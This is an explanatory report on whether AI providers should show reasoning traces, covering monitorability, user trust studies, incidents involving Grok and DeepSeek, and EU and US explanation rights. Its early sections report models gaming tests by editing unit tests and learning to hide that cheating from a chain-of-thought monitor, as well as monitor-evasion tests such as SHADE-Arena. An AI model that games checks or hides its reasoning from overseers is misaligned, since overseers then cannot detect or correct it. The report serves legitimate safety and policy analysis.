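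But some developers have cleaned up traces through training. In an April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that the model learned early on from transcripts of older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones, going back to models that "did have some incentives to minimize harmful content in reasoning strings". Anthropic doesn't name those models or connect the incentives with showing traces to users. Still, the habits of a cleaned-up trace could pass down to models whose traces the public never sees, even after a provider stops training on traces.

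### What happened when OpenAI penalised bad thoughts

The best evidence that training can damage a trace comes from a second experiment by Baker and colleagues, on a less advanced model than the one in their monitoring study. The model had to fix small programs so that they passed all their unit tests. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. GPT-4o monitored the model by reading only its trace.

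At first the reward depended only on passing the tests. The model soon learned that editing the tests was easier than fixing the program, and wrote about this openly. Halfway through training, the monitor was catching almost every cheat.

The researchers then trained another copy, which earned a reward only if it passed the tests and didn't trigger the monitor. This copy solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. But it still cheated fairly often, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical trace, the model discussed a few strategies and some files it wanted to check, then changed a test so it would always pass.

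The rewards explain why:

| What the model does | Reward for passing the tests | Reward with the penalty added |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes the program | Yes | Yes |
| Edits a test and writes about it in the trace | Yes | No |
| Edits a test without writing about it | Yes | Yes |

The penalty discourages open cheating, but it treats honest work and silent cheating the same. Training can make both more common.

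Mild pressure helped for a while. Baker and colleagues also tried letting the monitor reject suspicious solutions, with up to 32 attempts at each task. Early in training, the penalised model produced more honest solutions than the other copy without producing more cheats. About a quarter of the way through, cheats that got past the monitor became much more common for the penalised model but stayed rare for the other. A company could in theory stop training at the best moment, but it would need some other way to measure cheating. OpenAI had one only because it had designed these tasks to make cheating easy to detect.

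The cheats were also very simple. They would have been much easier to detect if the monitor had been shown the model's edits to the tests. The model might not have been able to carry out a complicated plan without writing about it.

A bigger gap between this experiment and the argument for hiding traces is that OpenAI penalised exactly the thoughts its monitor was looking for. A company preparing a trace for users might only discourage swearing or rambling, and a model could then still write openly about cheating. The damage to monitoring depends on how far the text that embarrasses the company overlaps with the text the monitor needs. There is certainly some overlap. For example, if a model considers manipulating its user, no company would want to display that reasoning, but every safety team would want to read it.

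### Graders that saw the trace by accident

During reinforcement learning, a grader, which can be ordinary software or another AI model, scores each of the model's attempts. If the grader can see the reasoning trace, the model may get a better score by tailoring the trace to the grader, even though nobody planned to reward that.

In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it still did not train on the model's reasoning. Four months later, it disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and a small set of science and maths tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

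In August, Anthropic published revised estimates for more models, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI made a similar disclosure in 2026. Redwood Research assessed an early draft in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

| Model | Estimated share of training episodes affected |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
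| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% |

The new figure for Mythos Preview is lower than the one from April, possibly because it counts only the exposed episodes that Anthropic later used for training. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after thinking it had removed almost all of them. OpenAI's 1.5% may apply to only part of GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning.

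These accidents weaken the link between showing a trace and training on it, because graders saw the raw traces of every model in the table even though the providers were withholding them from users. Claude Opus 4 is harder to interpret, because users could read most of its traces in full. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this model's traces were also exposed to training signals, apparently because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to avoid this. Redwood doesn't suggest that showing the traces to users contributed to the exposure.

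The measured effects are small or uncertain. Anthropic used SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long traces, earlier Claude models succeeded almost 0% of the time and Mythos Preview about 3.8%. In April, Anthropic thought it plausible, but didn't know, that the grading error had contributed to the increase. By August, according to Mowshowitz, it believed that the exposure had substantially damaged the model's monitorability, though it saw no sign that the traces had become less faithful.

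That is a strong conclusion to draw from SHADE-Arena, because Mythos Preview was also far more capable than its predecessors, which could explain the rise without any grading error. On Anthropic's other test with a secret side task, Mythos Preview sometimes did slightly better than Claude Opus and sometimes slightly worse. It was also worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret through a long conversation.

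OpenAI found no comparable change. Its monitorability score stayed fairly constant through the affected part of training, and giving the grader access to the trace had no easily measured effect on its scores. The company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, another affected model, and got the same result, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. The reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had caused, but pointed out that an average score could miss a rare but important change. For example, a model might mention a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader might mark it down each time. With 1.5% of episodes affected, this would happen about 15 times in every million episodes (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high). The model might then learn to stop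 mentioning the desire while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. The reviewer estimated a probability of about 3% that training had suppressed something of this kind.

Outsiders can't easily rule it out. Fifteen episodes in a million could still be a lot of training if the run was big enough, and OpenAI keeps the run's size secret for commercial reasons. Nearly all of the company's experiments used more affected samples than they needed to match its released models, and they mostly showed no substantial change in the properties measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. But a model might learn to hide an unwelcome goal faster or slower than these properties change.

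At least the larger errors were easy to find. Redwood suggested checking 100 random examples of what the graders received. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the sample would miss them all only about once in 4,000 tries. If only 0.2% were faulty, it would miss them all about four times in five. For smaller leaks, a company can replace the trace, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the score changes.

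OpenAI has built a system that automatically looks for such errors. Anthropic now hides traces from graders by default and is adding tripwires to detect leaks, according to the blog post *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026). A news report carried by the trading platform Webull gives the company's target as less than 0.1% of episodes.

### Can a model hide its reasoning on request?

OpenAI's March 2026 study seemed to make all this less worrying, because it found that models had little control over their traces. It tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each combined a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid certain keywords. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often stated in their traces that they were breaking the instruction, then continued to break it.

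Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, with one small open model's score falling by more than a factor of ten during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly.

These results matter for showing reasoning to users because a model that can control its trace well might adapt to its readers without any training on their reactions. That looked unlikely in March, but GPT-6 Astra's much higher score in September means that OpenAI's reassurance no longer holds for its newer models. Mythos Preview's small improvement at secret tasks had also suggested that models were getting better at this kind of control.

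The low scores didn't refute the argument about training, because they measured whether a model could change its behaviour when instructed, whereas training changes the model itself. The cheating model in OpenAI's 2025 experiment was never told to hide anything, but learned to because training rewarded it. OpenAI acknowledged in March that direct pressure on traces could make them less useful even if models had little deliberate control over them. It promised to report control scores for future models, beginning with the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which covers one of the models with the faulty grader.

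The instructions were also mostly about style and vocabulary, such as writing only in lowercase, so a model's ability to follow them may not predict whether it could leave out one incriminating sentence or hide a long plan.

### Keeping the pressure off the trace

Summaries remove the most obvious pressure. If a separate model writes the text that users see, the provider can train that model to be polite and leave the reasoning model alone. Baker and colleagues recommend this, but warn that some pressure can still reach the reasoning model. Suppose users choose between two responses, each shown with a summary of its reasoning. If an unpleasant thought in one summary puts them off, training on their choices will favour the reasoning behind the other response. A provider could avoid this by collecting ratings from people who see only the responses.

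Training on the answers can also affect the trace, even if the trace is hidden from users, because the same model writes both. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Claude models write out noticeably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that spillover from the answers matters more than the accidental grading. Claude sometimes reasons in the answer, where ordinary training rewards presentable reasoning. Anthropic describes the same spillover risk for Mythos Preview.

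Showing the raw trace without training on it is technically no harder than hiding it without training on it. Either way, the provider has to keep the trace away from its graders and check that it has succeeded. But showing the trace adds commercial pressure, because the company will get complaints and embarrassing screenshots, and training on the trace would be a quick way to stop them. OpenAI's argument is strongest as a point about self-discipline, because it makes sense for a company to hide the trace if it doubts that it could resist that pressure.

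But hiding the trace also means fewer people can notice when something goes wrong. Anthropic's grading error went undetected across several models. Casual readers might not have caught it either, since it's hard to notice that a model has stopped writing a particular sentence. Researchers who could give the same tasks to successive models and compare hundreds of traces would have a better chance of noticing.

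A few published excerpts aren't enough for outsiders to judge the pressure on a model's reasoning. When Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's errors, it congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding them, citing published snippets in which o3 openly described its intention to misbehave. OpenAI later found that its own graders had been reading traces. In its review of that disclosure, Redwood Research suggested it would be more useful for companies to publish how much a grader's scores change when it can see the trace, compared with how much they normally vary. Outsiders could then learn something about the pressure on the model without seeing any traces.

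A developer could test the whole argument by training two copies of a model on user ratings, showing raters the traces from only one copy, and comparing how well a monitor catches each copy misbehaving. Studies so far show that strong, direct pressure on a trace can make it useless for monitoring, but they don't measure how much harm comes from the weaker pressure of having users read it.

Until someone measures whether showing reasoning to users makes it less useful for monitoring, the cautious choice is to give ordinary users summaries. This is not a reason to withhold traces from outside auditors, because a provider can let them read the reasoning without training on their reactions.

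## What should a consumer chat product show?

Showing ordinary users summaries is the cautious choice for monitoring, but it may not help them much. In controlled studies from 2025 and 2026, people tended to trust a chatbot more when they saw its reasoning, but most ways of showing it did little to help them reject wrong answers. Links to sources seem more useful for checking answers. Seeing the reasoning has also let the public catch chatbots doing things that their answers didn't reveal.

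### Who can see the screen

Attackers can see anything a consumer chat app shows its users. The provider can monitor the model's reasoning without displaying it, so the case for displaying it depends on what users and the public gain.

Most users can't check a difficult answer from their own knowledge, and many follow a chatbot even when it is wrong. In an experiment described by PsyPost, people got about 46% of the answers right without AI, 71% with correct AI advice and about 31% with faulty AI advice. A good display would help people tell correct advice from faulty advice.

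Some users are also children, or adults in distress. They may be less able to ignore an alarming passage in a trace.

### Feeling informed and judging better

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten questions in the style of the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, and a chatbot to help answer them. One group saw only the chatbot's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the answers and the full reasoning trace.

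| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions people got right, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Questions people thought they got right | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the chatbot, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

People who saw summaries trusted the chatbot more than those who saw only answers, but they scored no better. All three groups thought they had got about eight questions right.

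The full trace looks harmful in this study, but the groups differed in other ways too. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose full traces aren't available, so the full-trace group used a smaller open-weight model. The researchers chose questions on which the two models scored equally well, but people could ask follow-up questions, and the smaller model may have handled those worse. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is more reliable, because both groups used GPT-5.

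In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had little chance of solving the problems themselves. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and there were five groups of 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
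|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In these figures, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and about as many wrong ones. That is a better result for traces than the one in the paper's abstract, which is that traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are correct. But people who saw a trace still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a trace is a poor safeguard. People who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a gap of seven percentage points could easily be chance.

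How helpful people found a trace was a poor guide to how well they judged the answer. When they rated a trace as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. Most of the answers with traces rated unhelpful were wrong, so people were often right to reject them. A summary that tidied up a confusing trace could remove this sign that the answer may be wrong.

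Extra trust is more of a problem when the user knows something that the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers with an AI adviser. In the second half of the task, people also saw a personality score for each candidate, which the researchers told them the AI couldn't see. People who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a brief version and 81.7% for those who saw a long one.

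The personality score improved people's accuracy by 18.2 percentage points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with the brief version and 15.0 with the long one. The differences are modest, and in the first half of the task, when people had no private information, the extra trust slightly helped them. But chat users often have private information, such as their medical history or knowledge of their family, and the chatbot may have only a sentence or two about it.

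Readers often miss errors in a model's reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in AI reasoning about moral situations and showed one example to each of 800 people. Readers noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details, but only 39% of the omissions. About 16% of readers reported an error in reasoning that had none, so some of the correct reports were probably guesses. Readers noticed fewer errors when the reasoning had a confident tone. Their trust in the system mostly depended on whether they agreed with its verdict. Everyone saw reasoning, so the study can't show whether they would have judged better without it.

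People also don't necessarily prefer the formats that help them most. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), the 50 participants preferred reasoning presented as a plan or a series of smaller problems, but they were better at finding planted errors in plain step-by-step text. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and often had high trust and little willingness to check.

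Even plain text is hard to interpret. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from traces to find out which ones affected what the model wrote later. They then asked 80 people to pick the sentence that mattered from four options. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. In one trace about a runner's training, the sentence that mattered was a filler remark about breaking the problem down step by step. A reader can still check the arithmetic in such a trace, but will probably misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

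Links to sources had a more useful effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people obscure factual questions along with a chatbot's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The explanations were the supporting details chatbots normally give, not reasoning traces.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with a right answer | Agreed with a wrong answer |
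|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links on their own made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

Chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between an explanation alone and an explanation with links. In the study, adding links reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, a worthwhile improvement that still left most people misled. The study's links were real and relevant, which isn't guaranteed in a chat app.

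### What displayed reasoning has exposed

In July 2025, people noticed that xAI's new Grok 4 model sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own (The Star, *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views*, 2025). The data scientist Jeremy Howard first documented this. He asked Grok about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations it gave concerned Musk's views (MacRumors, *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*, 2025). TechCrunch then found the same behaviour on several other controversial topics.

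Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, published one of these traces in full. Grok had to say in one word which side it supported. The displayed reasoning included a search for Musk's posts about the conflict. Grok answered "Israel", and anyone who read only that answer would not have known that Musk's posts had played a part.

xAI didn't dispute the behaviour. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the company explained that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions. It then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, so that it could align itself with the company. xAI changed its prompts and published the details.

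Grok's displayed reasoning had already embarrassed xAI that February. According to TechCrunch (2025), when users turned on Grok 3's "Think" setting and asked who spread the most misinformation, the reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump. TechCrunch reproduced this once before Grok went back to mentioning Trump.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed that Grok's prompt had temporarily included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change.

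People could also learn about the instruction without seeing the trace. In an archived conversation described by Euronews (2025), someone asked Grok to share its instructions, and its answer included the same one. Euronews also confirmed xAI's claim that it had removed the instruction.

DeepSeek's app exposed its censorship in January 2025 by deleting text it had already shown to users. When people asked about Tiananmen Square, it began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted the text and suggested talking about something else, according to Fortune (2025). Asia Business Daily describes a similar case about free speech, in which the app deleted a passage criticising China's government for putting state authority above individual rights. A separate filter probably removed these passages after the model had begun to write them.

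The reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model also showed signs of censorship. Willison (2025) quotes a trace, seen by the journalist Jon Keegan, that included plans to emphasise China's policies on ethnic unity and development in Xinjiang, and to "avoid any mention of controversies or allegations to stay compliant". Someone who saw only the answer might have taken it for the model's honest assessment.

The Google employee who defended summaries pointed out that very few people read the raw reasoning in the Gemini app, which is a good reason to doubt that traces help most users directly. But a few curious readers were enough to expose these incidents. Once they posted screenshots, other people could repeat the test and journalists could ask the company about it.

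A list of searches would have been enough to show users that Grok 4 was consulting Musk's views, without a full trace. The reasoning Willison published contained a few short notes and two searches, so it was closer to such a list than to a raw trace. xAI could have revealed February's instruction by publishing Grok's system prompt.

R1's self-censorship would be harder to expose if its reasoning trace were hidden. A model can learn in training to avoid a subject, so there may be no instruction or search that reveals the censorship. Researchers could still compare R1's answers with those of other models, but that evidence would be less direct.

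The public also can't count on traces to reveal such things, since traces are often unfaithful.

### Readers who could be harmed

Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot how many painkillers would be dangerous. A careful answer would express concern, ask whether the teenager is safe and give the number of a crisis line. In its reasoning, the model might first work through details that it leaves out of the answer, and speculate about whether the teenager is planning self-harm, in the detached tone that Anthropic warned about when it displayed Claude's reasoning.

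If a product shows the model's reasoning, a safety filter has to catch harmful text before it appears. DeepSeek's app deleted passages only after people had read them and taken screenshots. This was good for the public when the answer was political, but a few seconds of the wrong text could hurt a teenager in crisis. Checking each passage before showing it would prevent this but delay the display.

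Even harmless text can affect people who are looking for help. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before giving advice, the chatbot showed some of them a short passage of "thinking" for five seconds, either about being supportive or about relying on expert knowledge.

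The researchers used the same prompt to generate everyone's advice, but people who saw the supportive version rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 among those who saw no thinking. The expert version raised the score for understanding and trust from 61.7 to 71.6. One participant thought the pause meant the chatbot was taking its time to answer seriously. Others found the supportive version fake or "patronizing".

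The "thinking" in this study was a scripted statement of good intentions that had nothing to do with how the model produced its advice, so any extra trust was unearned. A provider could exploit this by displaying warm, thoughtful text that makes a lonely person more attached to the app without improving the advice.

The participants' average age was 45, and most of their problems were ordinary, such as stress at work. None of the studies above set out to test children or people in crisis, so there is little evidence about how raw traces would affect them. Age checks would help only partly, because adults can be in distress too and a chatbot may not recognise it. The safer default is to hide raw traces from everyone in a general-purpose app.

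### One health question, four displays

Suppose someone asks, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a sore knee?" They also take a diuretic (a "water tablet") but didn't think to mention it. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make lisinopril less effective. Together, the two drugs can also damage the kidneys, especially in someone who takes a diuretic.

The chatbot answers that a few days of ibuprofen at the normal dose should be fine. In its reasoning, the model considered the risk to the kidneys but assumed the person took no other medicines. It searched once, for the normal dose, and opened a health service's page about the drug.

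| Display | What the person sees besides the answer | How it could help them check | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Several hundred words, including the kidney risk and the assumption about other medicines | They could notice that the assumption is false | They may not read that far, or may take the length as a sign of care |
| Summary | A note that the model considered interactions and judged short-term use acceptable | Very little, unless it mentions the assumption | It may convince them that no further checking is needed |
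| Sources and actions | The search and a link to the page | They could read the page's warnings and notice that the search left out lisinopril | They may not click, or the page may not cover their case |
| Nothing | Nothing | They would have to ask a pharmacist or search for themselves | They may simply accept the answer |

The full trace contains the most useful sentence for this person, because only they know about the diuretic. But they would have to find that sentence and realise that it matters. The hiring experiment suggests that seeing the reasoning may make people slightly less inclined to use their own knowledge, even when they know that the AI lacks it.

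The summary is probably the least useful of the three displays for checking the answer. It shows that the reasoning covered interactions but leaves out the assumption that made the conclusion wrong, so the person could easily become more confident in a bad answer.

Unlike the trace or the summary, the list of sources and actions leads users to evidence from outside the model. If the model is wrong about ibuprofen, its trace will probably repeat the mistake, but a good medical page may correct it. An empty list would also be useful, because it would show that the model hadn't looked anything up.

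A list takes little space and gives someone copying the model much less to train on than a trace would. It needs some filtering, because a link can lead a vulnerable person to a harmful page.

*Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a more ambitious version of the list, which ranks the sources by how much they influenced the answer and lets the user remove one and run the request again. In one test, removing a social media profile changed a career recommendation from policy work to quantitative work. This kind of experiment could tell users more than a written explanation. Of the 50 people who tried the system, 46 rated the ranked list as helpful, but their ratings don't show that they caught more mistakes.

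The simplest improvement for the ibuprofen question is to change the answer itself. The chatbot could ask about other medicines first, or it could write, "This assumes you don't take a diuretic. If you do, check with a pharmacist before taking ibuprofen." The person would then see the crucial assumption without opening a trace or clicking a link. Giving the best argument against the answer would have a similar effect, and that approach had the most promising result in Palod and colleagues' study.

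A consumer chat product should put important assumptions and doubts in the answer and show a list of sources and actions next to it. It could offer a summary of the reasoning behind a button, but shouldn't present it as a way to check the answer. The button probably won't make readers more careful. In a study of 68 people, *Seeing the reasoning* (2026) found no significant difference between showing reasoning immediately, after a delay or on request. Participants did trust correct reasoning more than incorrect reasoning.

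Hiding raw traces from users would still deprive the public of one way to discover hidden instructions. Providers can partly make up for this by publishing their system prompts and letting independent researchers read traces and report what they find. A list of sources would have revealed Grok's searches for Musk's opinions in July 2025, but it might not have revealed the February instruction to protect him.

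## What can a person harmed by an AI's answer or decision find out?

Suppose the person with the sore knee takes the ibuprofen and ends up in hospital with kidney damage. They can reread the chatbot's answer, but the model's assumption that they took no other medicines is in a reasoning trace they never saw. Someone whose bank refuses them a loan on an AI model's recommendation may not even have the model's answer.

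People harmed by an AI's answer or decision may need an explanation good enough to contest it, a record of what happened, or an independent reader who can look at material they aren't allowed to see. A reasoning trace is a poor explanation but more useful as a record, though an incomplete one. It is most useful when someone independent can read and test it.

### What counts as an explanation in the EU

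The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that a computer system makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. Article 22 generally lets that person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The Court of Justice of the EU gave the most detailed guidance on that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. But the information the agency gave CK suggested her credit was very good. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain its logic, and the agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it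 from having to reveal more.

The Court ruled in February 2025 that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It suggested that the agency might tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

The ruling doesn't mention reasoning models, but a reasoning trace closely resembles a detailed description of every step. A bank that sent an applicant thousands of words of a model's reasoning would probably not meet its duty to explain. A trace may also fail the requirement to describe what the system actually did, because models often leave factors that changed their answers out of their traces. CK had already received an account of her credit that didn't match the actual decision, and the Court said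 the agency had to explain the difference.

A person can't easily check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the formula, the value it gave to each of her details, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. She could then have checked the agency's account. But the list could expose other people's data, and the agency considered its method secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company must show such material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria couldn't keep a law that generally refused access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

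This would be a sensible way to handle reasoning traces, which providers also guard partly for commercial reasons. It wouldn't require the provider to publish the trace or the applicant to read it. The GDPR also lets authorities demand information from companies that process data on someone else's behalf, so an authority could approach the AI provider if the bank had only a summary.

The main drawback is that it can take years. CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. That ruling only told the Vienna court how to interpret the law. The law could also change, because the European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR. These were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

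### A second right, with no practical effect yet

A bank can try to avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having an employee approve each refusal. The Court of Justice limited this tactic in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The rules might still not apply if an employee actually weighs the evidence.

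The EU's AI Act covers more of these cases. Under the current text of *Article 86*, published by the AI Act Service Desk, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when a deployer bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

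This right is in law, but people cannot use it yet. The AI Act began to apply generally in August 2026, but a law known as the AI Omnibus postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes credit assessment.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk, so Article 86 has no practical effect. The European Commission described this consequence in a presentation on its original proposal, which circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025).

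Some people may have to wait longer. Under the final text of the Omnibus (Council of the EU, 2026), the Act will cover a high-risk system already in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private bank that installs a loan system in 2026 and never significantly changes its design might therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.

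Researchers and campaigners disagree about how much the new right will add. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already has an equivalent and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, is more hopeful. BEUC wants explanations to help people recognise a breach of the law, such as a lack of effective human supervision, and complain to a regulator. It also wants companies to explain significant decisions without being asked, and to give reasons if they refuse.

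BEUC's reading requires a lot from one document. A short explanation that helps an applicant correct a mistake is unlikely to reveal that the developers used biased data. A regulator who can inspect the system is much more likely to find that out.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

For decades, US law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main rule, Regulation B, a lender that turns down a consumer must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Its reasons must accurately describe the factors it considered, whatever technology it used.

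However, the official commentary on Regulation B says a lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. The lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the applicant's was too short. The EU court's suggestion would be more informative, because people would learn what might have changed the decision.

As in the EU, a lender couldn't simply copy its reasons from the model's reasoning trace. If the trace left out a factor that affected the model's recommendation, the lender's notice could be wrong even if the lender had copied the trace honestly.

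### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank for a loan to buy a used car. A reasoning model hosted by another company reads her application and bank statements. The bank has instructed the model to recommend refusal if she would have less than €200 a month left, and otherwise to use its judgement. The bank automatically follows the recommendation.

She pays €450 in rent to a private landlord. The model counts the rent she declared, then mistakes the same payments on her bank statement for repayments on a loan she hasn't mentioned.

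| Monthly budget | Correct figures | The model's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Income | €2,300 | €2,300 |
| Rent | −€450 | −€450 |
| Living costs | −€1,000 | −€1,000 |
| Existing loan | −€150 | −€150 |
| Supposed undeclared loan | €0 | −€450 |
| Repayments on the new loan | −€250 | −€250 |
| Left over | €450 | €0 |

The trace contains this mistake. In it, the model also mentions purchases from a baby shop and writes that her income may soon fall, then writes that it shouldn't take this into account.

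What she can do about the refusal depends on what she receives.

| What she receives | What she learns | What she can do next |
|---|---|---|
| A letter saying she didn't meet the bank's criteria | Almost nothing | Guess what went wrong |
| A US-style reason: "excessive obligations in relation to income" | The bank thinks she owes too much | Ask which debts it counted |
| An explanation of what would have changed the result | Without the supposed loan, she would have had €450 left | Send proof that the payments were rent |
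| A summary of the reasoning | The model compared her income with her commitments | Little, unless it mentions the supposed loan |
| The full trace | The mistake, and the remark about the baby shop | Correct the mistake and ask about discrimination |

The explanation is the most useful of these for getting the loan. It is short, it concerns a fact she knows better than the bank does, and she can see from it what evidence to send. She could find the same mistake in the trace, but she would have to read much more and recognise which line mattered.

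But only the trace shows that the model had identified her purchases at the baby shop. The bank might leave them out of an honest explanation, because the model wrote that it would ignore them. If the purchases did count against her, she might have a discrimination claim, but without the trace she would have no reason to suspect it.

The trace can't prove that the purchases mattered. The model may have ignored them, as it wrote, or they may have affected its assessment of her finances. An expert could test this by correcting the rent and running the application 100 times with the purchases and 100 times without. If the model recommended refusal 30 times with them and only five times without, they probably affected its recommendations, despite what it wrote. The expert would need the same version of the model and the same instructions.

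If the trace hadn't mentioned the baby shop, that would have been weak evidence that the model didn't use it. A suspicious remark in a trace is a good reason to investigate, but a regulator who suspects discrimination should run the test even if the trace contains no such remark.

The trace may also be hard to get. The woman could argue that the passages about her are personal data, which the GDPR entitles her to see. She would have a reasonable case, since the Court of Justice has treated a company-generated credit profile as personal data. But if the bank's provider is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the bank can't hand over the text, because it received at most a summary and an encrypted reasoning block.

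That block could be important evidence, because if the provider has stored nothing, the block in the bank's logs may be the only surviving copy of the trace. An authority could ask the bank for the block and then ask the provider to decrypt it. The provider couldn't do so if it had retired the old encryption keys, as Panfilov and colleagues recommend for security. A bank that deletes the blocks from its logs to protect customers' data could also destroy evidence that one of those customers needs.

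### What claimants have obtained from chatbot companies

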